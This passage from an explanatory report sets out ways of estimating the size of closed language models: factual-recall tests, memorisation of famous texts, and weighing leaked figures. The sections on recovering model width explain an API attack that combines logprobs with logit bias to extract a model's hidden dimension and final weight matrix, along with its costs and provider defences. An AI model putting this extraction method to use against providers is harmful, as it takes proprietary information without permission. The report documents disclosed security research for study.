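The estimate of 4.7T is a revision. The first version, which Li released in April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7T parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3T, and the figures spread quickly on social media. The fit looked excellent, as the line explained 91.7% of the variation in the scores of 89 open-weight models and the 90% interval was a factor of 3.0.

Two researchers, Sturgeon and Chan, then reran Li's code and found two main problems. The first was in the scoring. In that version, a model lost a full mark for each wrong answer, so a small model that guessed at every hard question could score well below zero in the upper tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zeros. This "flooring" raised small models' scores much more than large models' and made the fitted line flatter.

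A flatter line gives larger size estimates because each extra point of score corresponds to a bigger increase in parameters. In the revised paper, Li finds that with the full penalty for wrong answers, the line rises by 16.5 points per tenfold increase in size with flooring and by 29.5 points without it. A closed model scoring 10 points above the largest calibration model would therefore be estimated at about 4.0 times that model's size with flooring, but only 2.2 times without it.

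Second, Sturgeon and Chan judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the hard tiers. Many of these were about a researcher who shared a name with another researcher. One was about when Oxford University began, which is ambiguous because teaching there goes back to at least 1096 but its royal charter dates from 1248.

After removing the flooring and the flawed questions, Sturgeon and Chan estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5T parameters, with a 90% interval of 256B to 8.3T. They presented this figure to show that defensible changes to the scoring could move the estimate by a factor of more than six, not as the likely true size. The corrections moved the estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about 1T parameters, closer to the true size, from 3.1T to 680B, but moved the estimate for the 32B Qwen 3 model further away, from 34B to 23B.

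Li accepted the criticism, explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and website in about four days without outside review, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. He also listed the estimates that different choices would have given for GPT-5.5:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Flooring | R², all open models | GPT-5.5, all open models | GPT-5.5, MoE models only |
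|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No effect | 0.908 | 7.6T | 10.4T |
| Half a mark | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3T | 8.4T |
| Half a mark | No | 0.878 | 3.1T | 4.2T |
| One mark | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8T | 7.8T |
| One mark | No | 0.784 | 1.9T | 2.6T |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that the line explains. Li picked the settings largely by maximising R², but it is a poor way to choose between these rows, because the first and third differ by only 0.03 in R² while one estimate is more than twice the other.

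The revised paper drops the penalty, so no score can fall below zero and flooring no longer matters. According to Pine AI's documentation, the results also now exclude 89 flawed questions. With these changes and a slightly larger calibration set, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 4.7T. Li defends the new scoring because it leaves nothing to adjust towards a desired answer. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that the resulting sizes are right. In the revised paper's own comparison, estimates for GPT-5.5 still range from 972B to 4.9T, depending on the penalty and the flooring.

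### Why a close fit did not protect the estimate

R² depends heavily on how widely the calibration models vary in size. The largest has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a threefold error is small compared with that range. The MoE models cover a much narrower range, and a line fitted to them alone has an R² of 0.67. But it estimates their sizes about as accurately as the line for all 93 models, with a median error of 1.58× compared with 1.52×. An R² of 0.91 is therefore a poor guide to the error for any one model.

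It is even less informative about models larger than those in the calibration set. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6T, and Moonshot's Kimi models, at about 1T, reach a trillion parameters. The highest score of any of them is 77.3%, for V4 Pro with reasoning turned on, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 requires extending the line by more than five points. Extrapolating from V4 Pro's own score with the same slope gives about 3.4T for GPT-5.5. Li warns that estimates above about 1T are less certain than the stated interval implies. Adding Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, with 2.8T parameters, to the calibration set would help constrain the upper end of the line.

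The test also has too few questions hard enough to distinguish the largest models. GPT-5.5 answers at least 95% correctly in each of the first five tiers, so only the last two can separate it from a larger model. Tier 6 consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, so Gemini's own score on that tier is not evidence of its size. The tier may also favour other models whose training data resembles Google's.

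The estimate also isn't a true lower bound, although the argument from storage capacity suggests one. The fitted line shows how much a typical model of each size recalls, not the most a model of that size could recall. Training on more text, or on text with more facts, can put a model well above the line. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284B parameters, but its score implies 1.5T, which is 5.4 times the true count. If OpenAI's data gave GPT-5.5 the same advantage, its true size would be under 1T.

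The method can also greatly underestimate a model's size. It puts Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 405B Llama 3.1, at 22B. Li left out of the calibration set any models that refused far too often or that fine-tuning had damaged, so the published error figures describe models without these problems. An outsider often can't tell whether a closed model has them.

### Refusals look like ignorance

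A model that doesn't recall a fact can guess or decline to answer. Under the revised scoring, a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Developers increasingly train their models to decline when unsure, which makes the models more trustworthy but lowers their scores on this test.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how large the effect can be, because its size is public and the same product can run with or without reasoning:

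| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6T) | Tier 5 correct | Tier 5 wrong | Tier 5 refused | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 34% | 2% | 64% | 181B |
| Reasoning on | 84% | 12% | 4% | 2.2T |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 12. Reasoning matters much less for most models, and it raised scores by about 2 points on average in the first version.

Claude Opus 4.8 probably has the same problem. It scores 61.9%, which implies 236B parameters, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scores 73.5%, which implies 1.3T. Anthropic may have made the newer model smaller, but refusals more likely explain most of the gap. In tier 5, Opus 4.8 declined about 55% of the questions and got only 4% wrong, much like V4 Pro with reasoning off. If it had correctly answered every question it declined, its score would have been 96% and the estimate about 35T. Neither 236B nor 35T is plausible, but the test alone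 can't determine where the true size falls between them.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, the score fell from 72.6% to 51.1% and the share of refusals in tier 5 rose from 15% to 85%. Taken literally, the scores imply that Anthropic shrank the model from 1.1T to about 50B parameters, but the drop may instead reflect the rise in refusals.

Penalising wrong answers reduces this bias, because wrong guesses then lower a model's score. But the size of the penalty is arbitrary, and it affects developers differently. When Li raised it from zero to two marks, the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely declines to answer, fell from 2.2T to 1.3T, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which declines more often, rose from 538B to 1.5T. An outsider should therefore publish the refusal rate next to any such estimate. Pine AI's repository also lists a newer version of the test that reports a range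 to allow for refusals, and a document on how little it would take for an operator to manipulate its own estimate. Manipulation is a realistic concern because the questions are public and a developer could train on them.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of shared weights

Wrong answers are also informative, because two products built on the same weights often give the same false founding year, which separately trained models rarely do. In the first version of the test, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the obscure questions that both got wrong. The median for pairs of models from different companies was zero.

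Comparing two models' wrong answers can help an outsider decide whether a size estimate for one also applies to the other. Consecutive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong answer to less than 10% of the questions that both missed, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model each time or changed it substantially. However, the counts are small, and the test can wrongly suggest that two models are related. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions that both missed, although different companies made them.

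### Predicting the next word of famous texts

Testing a model on facts requires a judge to mark the answers and a rule for handling refusals. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) avoids both by measuring how well a model has memorised famous texts. The method relies on the assumption that *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and similar works occur many times in every developer's training data. If they do, differences in how well models have memorised them should come mainly from size.

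The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 37 famous texts and cut fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, at 100 random positions per length.
2. Ask the model for the next word, using five different wordings of the request, and count the answer as correct if any of the five attempts is right.
3. Do the same with four obscure texts, and subtract the result to get a second set of figures that allows for general skill at predicting text.
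4. Combine the resulting 444 accuracy figures into a single index, z, and convert the index to a size.

Altogether this takes 123,000 requests per model. To calculate z, Nikolić uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the figures that varies most between models. A curve fitted to 19 dense open-weight models with 8B to 405B parameters then gives the size in billions:

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

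A model with z = 2, for example, would have about 142B parameters, and each further unit of z multiplies the size by 1.86. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn and estimated its size from the others, all 19 estimates were within a factor of 2 of the true size, including the one for Hermes 3, whose size Li's line underestimates by a factor of about 20. But 19 models is a small sample, and none is larger than 405B.

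The evidence for the main assumption is good but incomplete. Nikolić ranked the texts by how accurately each of 56 models predicted them. The rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. This shows that the same texts are easy for every model, but not that every model was trained on them equally often. If a developer repeated all 37 texts twice as many times in training, the ranking would be similar but accuracy would be higher, so the model would look larger than it is.

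Nikolić also uses a statistical test to compare models in pairs. If two models remember the texts equally well, each is equally likely to score higher on any given text. The test averages the accuracy gap on each text, then flips the signs of those averages in many combinations to see how often chance would produce as large a total gap. Among the dense models, the test was correct about 91% of the time when it identified one model as larger, and it detected 87% of the true differences.

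For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on total size, reasoning that a model that uses a fraction of its weights for each word can't remember more than a dense model of the same total size. The bound is the greater of half the size given by the curve and the size of the largest dense model that the mixture-of-experts model beats in the paired test.

Nikolić reports that the bound held for all 16 open-weight MoE models tested, but a size listed by Li implies that it held for only 15. By Nikolić's figures, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The lowest was for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, with a bound of 111B for a model of about 1T. The highest was for WizardLM-2 8x22B, with a bound of 151B and a listed size of 176B. That listed size is eight times 22B, which is an overcount because the experts in this design share some of their layers. Li lists Mixtral 8x22B,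 the model from which Microsoft built WizardLM-2, at 141B, which would make the bound about 7% too high.

Before the halving, the curve put WizardLM-2 at 302B, well above either figure for its size. An MoE model can therefore look larger than it is, contrary to the argument behind the bound. The bounds are still a fairly reliable minimum, with one small failure in 16 cases, but they depend on a safety margin that worked for these models, not on a strict limit.

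The method also covers fewer models than Li's. Nikolić had to exclude models whose reasoning users can't turn off, such as OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro, because reasoning could improve the predictions. The method would also underestimate the size of a model trained not to reproduce books word for word.

### GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 under both methods

Both papers cover GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives Li's figures for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The revised figures follow from the published scores and fitted line. Nikolić doesn't treat the values from the curve as size estimates for closed models, because most of those models may be mixtures of experts, but the values are useful for comparison.

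| Model | Li, first version | Li, revised (90% interval) | Nikolić, value from curve | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2T | 2.2T (0.7T–6.9T) | 122B | 111B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3T | 1.6T (0.5T–5.1T) | 866B | 433B |

The two papers disagree about whether GPT-4.1 or Opus 4.6 is larger. In Li's revised results, GPT-4.1 is about 1.4 times as large as Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's curve makes Opus 4.6 seven times as large as GPT-4.1. Their central figures are within a factor of two of each other for Opus 4.6 but 18 times apart for GPT-4.1. The papers don't strictly contradict each other, because Li's estimates are all above Nikolić's lower bounds.

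Part of the reason may be that GPT-4.1 guesses more readily. In tier 6 it answered 47% of the questions correctly and 52% wrongly, declining almost none, whereas Opus 4.6 with reasoning on declined more than a third. Some of GPT-4.1's guesses will have been lucky, and Opus 4.6 will have declined some questions it could have answered. Guessing can't explain the whole gap, because even with the heaviest penalty for wrong answers, the estimate for GPT-4.1 is still 1.3T parameters.

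GPT-4.1 could also be a mixture of experts with a very large total size and few active parameters, which would explain the differing estimates if predicting the next word depends more on active size than recalling facts does. Or OpenAI may have trained it to avoid reciting long passages, which would lower only Nikolić's figure. Nobody outside OpenAI has the information to choose between these explanations. The sample run in the documentation for Pine AI's public code also gives GPT-4.1 a score of 63.9% and a size of 400B, compared with 77.2% and 2.2T in the paper, though the sample may be out of date.

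GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111B parameters, which Nikolić interprets as a sign that OpenAI stopped increasing the size of its models and improved them in other ways. OpenAI may have done so, but equal lower bounds are weak evidence for it. All three models got 111B because that is the size of Cohere's Command A, the largest dense model that each of them beat. MiMo-V2-Pro, with about 1T parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400B, got the same bound for the same reason.

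## Recovering a model's width from its API outputs

An outsider who can get enough of a closed model's raw output scores can calculate its width (the hidden dimension) without a calibration set. The methods in the last three sections instead infer size from the behaviour of other models, so their accuracy depends on how typical the closed model is. In early 2024 two research groups calculated the widths of OpenAI models from their output scores, and OpenAI confirmed one group's results. But width is only one of the numbers that determine parameter count, and API providers have since restricted the outputs that the method needs.

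### Why the outputs reveal the width

In its last step, a language model multiplies a hidden vector of length h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. This gives V scores, called logits, which the model converts into probabilities. V is usually much larger than h. MAI-Base-1, for example, calculates 200,019 logits from a vector of 6,656 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

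For example, suppose a toy model has h = 2 and five tokens, and three prompts, A, B and C, produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

| Token | Row of W | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

An outsider sees only the last three columns, but can work out that C = 2A − B in every row. The output for any other prompt would also be a weighted sum of A and B. Each output contains five numbers, but the outputs have only two independent directions, so the outsider can conclude that the width is 2.

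The general proof is short. Suppose an outsider collects the logits for n prompts. Let X be the h × n matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors, and Z the V × n matrix whose columns are the logits. Then

Z = W × X

Every column of Z is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so the rank of Z, which is its number of linearly independent columns, is at most h. If the columns of W are linearly independent, W maps different hidden vectors to different logits, so Z has the same rank as X. That rank is h once the prompts have produced h linearly independent hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues argue that a trained model is very unlikely to break either condition.

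APIs usually return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, instead of logits. For any one prompt, the logprobs equal the logits minus a number that is the same for every token. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes that number, and the argument then works as before.

Rounding makes the rank harder to find because rounded outputs are never exact weighted sums of one another. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a matrix and gives each a singular value that measures how far the data extend in that direction. In the toy example, the singular values are 10.4, 5.8 and 0. If a rounding error changed the last logit for C from 1 to 1.01, the third value would be about 0.0025, more than 2,000 times smaller than the second. Carlini and colleagues find the largest proportional drop between consecutive singular values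 and take the number of values before it as the width.

The outsider needs more than h prompts, because the outputs from fewer prompts would usually all be independent and show no drop. The scores must also cover more than h tokens, the same ones for every prompt, but they need not cover the whole vocabulary. The number of scores needed therefore grows with the square of the width, from about 1 million for a width of 1,024 to 17 million for 4,096.

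### Tests on open-weight models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models of known width.

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

When Carlini and colleagues collected fewer than 2,048 outputs from Pythia-1.4B, they found as many sizeable singular values as outputs. Collecting more than 2,048 outputs did not produce any more sizeable values. The largest drop in size came after the 2,047th value, and they attribute the missing dimension to the model's normalisation step, which rescales the hidden vector before the last multiplication.

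The method underestimates GPT-2 Small's width by 1.4%. The researchers examined the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that they varied in only 757 directions at the model's default numerical precision. At higher precision all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen had much smaller singular values than the rest. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than it has.

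An outsider can also use the same outputs to work out which type of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and models usually then add a fixed vector that restores it. If the outsider subtracts the average output from all the outputs, the fixed vector cancels and the measured width falls by one. RMSNorm, the main alternative, doesn't subtract the average, so the width stays the same. Carlini and colleagues correctly identified the normalisation type for the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA designs. They also found that the width fell by one in OpenAI's ada and babbage, as expected for models based on GPT-3, which inherited most of its architecture from GPT-2.

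### The widths of OpenAI's models

Production APIs did not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's API gave logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, for example to block a word. Researchers could combine the two features to work out the scores of tokens outside the top five.

Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They tested five OpenAI models with the company's advance permission.

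| Model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. This validation is unusually strong because developers of closed models rarely confirm outsiders' estimates. The company asked the researchers not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths, and they agreed.

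For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the last matrix itself, for $4 and $12 respectively. They could determine it only up to an unknown h × h transformation, because changes to the last matrix can be offset by changes in earlier layers, leaving the outputs identical. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to those earlier layers, because it fails when the layers include nonlinear steps. The last matrix holds a tiny share of a large model's weights. In MAI-Base-1, it has 1.33B weights, or 0.14% of the total.

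Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at the same time and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from the model, and they estimated that such a measurement costs under $1,000. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and 4,650th.

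Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless estimated the width at 4,096. They reasoned that developers traditionally choose powers of two, and that errors in the collected outputs would make the width look too large. A corrupted output is generally not a weighted sum of the others, so it adds one to the measured width, and 504 of them would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. Some corruption is plausible, since OpenAI's API returned slightly different results for identical queries, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers designed their procedure to allow for these differences.

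The measurement is better evidence for an upper limit of about 4,650 than for 4,096. Developers often choose widths that are not powers of two, such as 1,536 for babbage-002 and 5,120 or 6,656 for some LLaMA models. These are all multiples of 512, as is 4,608, which lies within the measured range and would require few or no corrupted outputs. Later papers from the same group don't rely on the guess of 4,096. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists 4,650 as an upper limit, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,600.

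### From width to parameter count

In a standard dense model, the attention block of each layer has four matrices of h × h weights, and the feed-forward block has two matrices of h × 4h. Together they have 4h² + 8h² = 12h² weights, so

N ≈ 12 × layers × h²

The formula omits the embeddings and the last matrix. It also requires the number of layers, which the low-rank argument can't provide because the last matrix works the same way however many layers come before it. The table compares the formula's estimates with the published sizes of four models whose width and depth are known.

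| Model | Width | Layers | Formula | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4B | 6.9B |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 64B | 70B |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4B | 13B active, 47B total |
| MAI-Base-1 | 6,656 | 78 | 41B | 34.7B active, 962B total |

The formula underestimates the size of the two dense models by less than 10%. For the mixtures of experts, it is within about a factor of two of the active size, but the total size is 7 times the formula's figure for Mixtral and 23 times for MAI-Base-1. Pythia-6.9B and Mixtral have the same width and number of layers, so an outsider who knew both numbers couldn't tell from them that Mixtral has almost seven times as many parameters.

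If gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives 6.4B parameters. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the input embedding and the last matrix would add roughly 0.8B. Finlayson and colleagues reach a similar figure because most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7B parameters. They apply this estimate only to active parameters and warn that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more in total.

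The depth is a guess, however. In the table above, the width is between 85 and 128 times the number of layers. A dense model with proportions in this range would have 6.4B to 9.7B parameters if its width is 4,096, and about 9B to 14B if its width is 4,650. Uncertainty about the width affects the estimate much less than uncertainty about whether the model is a mixture of experts.

### Where the 20B figure for gpt-3.5-turbo came from

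*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) had already given a different figure for the same model. The paper presented a small Microsoft model for writing code, with 75M parameters, and compared it with nine other systems. Its results table listed gpt-3.5-turbo at 20B parameters, alongside models of published size such as StarCoder at 15.5B. The paper cited no source for the 20B figure.

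Many readers took the number for inside information because Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner. The AI news site The Decoder called it a "leak", in quotation marks, and said OpenAI had presumably distilled and compressed its 175B GPT-3 on a large scale.

The researchers soon withdrew the paper. In the withdrawal notice, which SomeOddCodeGuy quotes in *Clearing up confusion*, they admitted that they had no "direct knowledge or verification" of the figure and had relied solely on one article, which they had not cited. The notice links to a Forbes article from February 2023 that contrasted ChatGPT with GPT-3 in passing as "20 billion vs. 175 billion parameters". The quoted passage gives no source for either number. According to SomeOddCodeGuy, the article appeared before OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo, so it couldn't have described that model specifically.

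The figure therefore had no more authority coming from Microsoft's researchers than from Forbes. The measured width makes it unlikely for a standard dense model. With a width of 4,096, such a model would need 99 layers to reach 20B parameters, more than Llama 3 70B has at twice the width. Even with a width of 4,650, it would need 77. Finlayson and colleagues note that abnormally narrow or wide models often perform worse. A mixture of experts with 20B total parameters could easily have the measured width, so the measurement doesn't rule the figure out.

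### How providers restricted the method

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023 and waited for them to respond before publishing. Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited how customers could combine logprobs with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

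An OpenAI customer reported in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that logit_bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the logprobs that the API returned. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user found that the API now gave logprobs for the top 20 tokens instead of the top 5. This provides more information about each prompt, but far less than scores for several thousand fixed tokens would.

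The restriction made the method more expensive but not impossible. If a provider still offers logit bias, the token the model chooses reveals a little about the underlying scores. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering a full output from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 800,000 API calls without logprobs and 25,000 with them. Carlini and colleagues found more efficient techniques, the best of which needed 3.7 queries per logit without logprobs and 0.25 with them.

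Removing logit bias would stop the known methods, but customers use it to block unwanted tokens and control the form of the output. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a provider could let customers list forbidden tokens instead. The provider could also add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful, or watch for suspicious patterns of queries, which attackers can often evade. A more thorough defence is to insert a nonlinear step between two final matrices, with the intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. The logits would then no longer be confined to h dimensions, but the extra matrix would be very large.

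A provider could also fake the width by adding extra columns to the last matrix, at right angles to the real ones, and extending the hidden vector with random noise. The added columns are large enough to produce realistic singular values but too small to change the model's predictions noticeably. When Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, its width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. An outsider who knew the model's depth would overestimate the size of its layers by a factor of 1.8. OpenAI's confirmation rules this out for the five models that Carlini and colleagues tested, but a width would be less certain if the provider knew about the method and had not confirmed the figure.

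Carlini and colleagues treated the method as a security flaw because they had extracted part of a commercial model's weights and others might extend the attack. Finlayson and colleagues instead recommended that providers consider leaving the access in place. They argued that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that customers benefit from being able to check which model they are paying for.

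Providers have mostly chosen to restrict the API access this method needs. When Finlayson and colleagues published their 2025 paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the absence of logprobs was a bug, and a reply said the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. OpenAI's help page still documents logit bias, but only in general terms, so it isn't evidence that the GPT-6 models accept it. The published measurements are all of OpenAI models from early 2024 or before, and an outsider shouldn't expect to measure a current flagship's width this way.

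### Model signatures and low-rank structure

The h-dimensional space that contains a model's outputs also identifies the model, because two separately trained models almost never share a space. Finlayson and colleagues showed this in 2024 with saved versions of Pythia-70M from different points in its training. An output from one version lay in that version's space but not in the spaces of the versions saved just before and after it.

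An outsider could use this to check whether a size estimate for one version of a model still applies to the next. If the outputs change but the space they span doesn't, the developer has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the developer has altered the last matrix. This could mean a new model or just ordinary fine-tuning, so only a change in width would suggest a different size. The test could also expose a company that sells someone else's open-weight model as its own, though the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

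This kind of signature is easy to forge, since anyone who has recovered the space can make up new outputs that lie in it. The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues describes one that is much harder to fake. Normalisation gives every hidden vector about the same length before any learned scaling, so the vectors lie on a sphere in h dimensions. The last matrix stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse, on which every output lies. When the researchers compared four open-weight models and an earlier version of one of them, the model that produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude.

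Recovering the ellipse takes far more data than finding the width. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the width, and the API cost grows slightly faster than its cube. The researchers estimated the cost using OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
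| A 70B model at gpt-4-turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

For babbage-002 this is about 500 times what Carlini and colleagues paid to find the width. The computation is an even greater obstacle, because fitting an ellipse takes time proportional to the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues succeeded with a 1M-parameter model of width 64, but estimated, by rough extrapolation from much smaller cases, that a typical 70B model would take thousands of years. They propose that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether the provider's model had produced a particular output. An outsider who recovered the ellipse would learn more about the last layer, but nothing about depth or the number of experts.

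The low-rank property also makes outputs easy to compress. Nazir and colleagues show that slightly more than h logprobs contain all the information in the final hidden vector. For gpt-3.5-turbo, about 4,600 values could therefore replace the full list of 100,277. The team uses the compressed outputs to reconstruct hidden prompts, which gives providers a reason unrelated to model size to withhold logprobs.

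Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for similar structure in longer pieces of text. They built matrices whose rows are prompts and whose columns cover many possible continuations. The entries show how likely each next token is under the model. For a wide range of open-weight models, a matrix of much lower rank could closely approximate these matrices. The pattern emerges early in pretraining and is not a consequence of the last layer's width.

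This second kind of structure is less useful for estimating size. In the open-weight model OLMo-7B, the singular values decline gradually, roughly following a power law, instead of dropping sharply at one point. An outsider who measured them for a closed model would find no cut-off that reveals its width or any other dimension of its architecture.

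## Weighing leaks, rumours and accidental disclosures

Most APIs no longer return the scores an outsider would need to measure a model's width, and they never revealed its depth or number of experts. Such figures for closed models usually come from leaks, rumours or offhand remarks. They may be exactly right, or they may be garbled, invented or copied from someone else's guess.

### Tests for a leaked figure

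An outsider should first ask who could have known the leaked figure. The people who trained a model know its size, and some engineers at the cloud company that hosts it or the chip company that tunes software for it may know it too. An investor or a podcast guest knows it only if one of those people shared it.

Several reports of the same figure are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate sources. If a report is four times as likely to appear when the figure is right as when it is wrong, one report moves even odds to 4 to 1, and a second, independent report moves them to 16 to 1. If the second writer copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the copy would have appeared whether or not the figure was right. Shared mistakes and shared odd details are signs of copying. A claim that GPT-5.5 has about 10T parameters, for instance, may go back to Li's unrevised estimate of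 9.7T.

An outsider can check the numbers in a detailed leak against one another and against physical evidence. The parameter counts of the model's parts should add up to the stated total, and the training compute should be consistent with the model's size and the amount of training text. The chips must have existed when the model was trained, and a model of that size must be able to run at the speed customers see.

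A source's motives also matter. A chip company benefits when people believe that models are enormous, and a newsletter benefits from having exclusive details to sell. Their figures may still be correct, but a figure that someone disclosed against their own interest deserves more trust.

### Where the GPT-4 figures came from

The best-known leak of this kind concerns GPT-4, and its history starts before the model's release. Seven weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, offered subscribers a description of specific techniques that OpenAI would use in it. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the Patel of Patel and Han.)

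Ten days after GPT-4's launch, the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. Thompson (2023) of LifeArchitect.ai quotes the article as drawing on eight people familiar with "the inside story". That story was the history of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, so a source could know it well without knowing the model's size.

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the driving-software company Comma.ai, said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part, and that it did "16 inferences". He claimed to know "some rough numbers on the weights" but less about the training, and he named no source. The figures also suited his argument that secretive companies are usually hiding something "not that cool".

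Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same" and that such information "is passed around". The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) treated such reactions as a sign that the rumour was credible. The reactions show that the rumour was circulating among well-connected people, but Chintala and Hotz could have heard it from the same person.

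The detailed figures come from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a SemiAnalysis report published on 10 July 2023 that cited "many sources" without naming them. SemiAnalysis sold the details to subscribers, and most other people know them from a Twitter thread that a user called Yampeleg posted and later deleted. According to Thompson's copy of the thread, GPT-4 has about 1.8T parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111B parameters each, two of which process any given token, and about 55B shared attention parameters.

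The Decoder wrote that the new report confirmed most of what Hotz and others had said. But the two accounts describe different designs, and agree mainly on the total:

- Hotz: 8 × 220B = 1,760B
- SemiAnalysis: 16 × 111B + 55B = 1,831B

The details look related. Two experts of 111B parameters total 222B, close to Hotz's 220B, and both accounts include the number 16, one as a count of inferences and the other as a count of experts. Hotz may have heard a garbled version of the facts that SemiAnalysis later printed, possibly from a SemiAnalysis reader, since Patel and Wong write that the January article had already described GPT-4's architecture at a high level. The two accounts probably share a source, so the second adds detail but little independent support.

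Copying also introduced errors. Thompson's one-line summary of the thread gives GPT-4 "15x 120B parameter experts", but the thread gives 16 of 111B. In the thread, 15 is the number of groups OpenAI split the layers into for training, and 120 is the number of layers. By coincidence, 15 × 120B is also 1.8T, so someone who checked only the total would miss the mistake.

### Checking the arithmetic

The thread contains enough numbers to test several of them against the others.

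| Quantity | Leaked figure | Calculated from other leaked figures |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8T | 16 × 111B + 55B = 1,831B |
| Active parameters | About 280B | 2 × 111B + 55B = 277B |
| Forward pass, per token | About 560 trillion FLOP | 2 × 277B = 554 billion FLOP |
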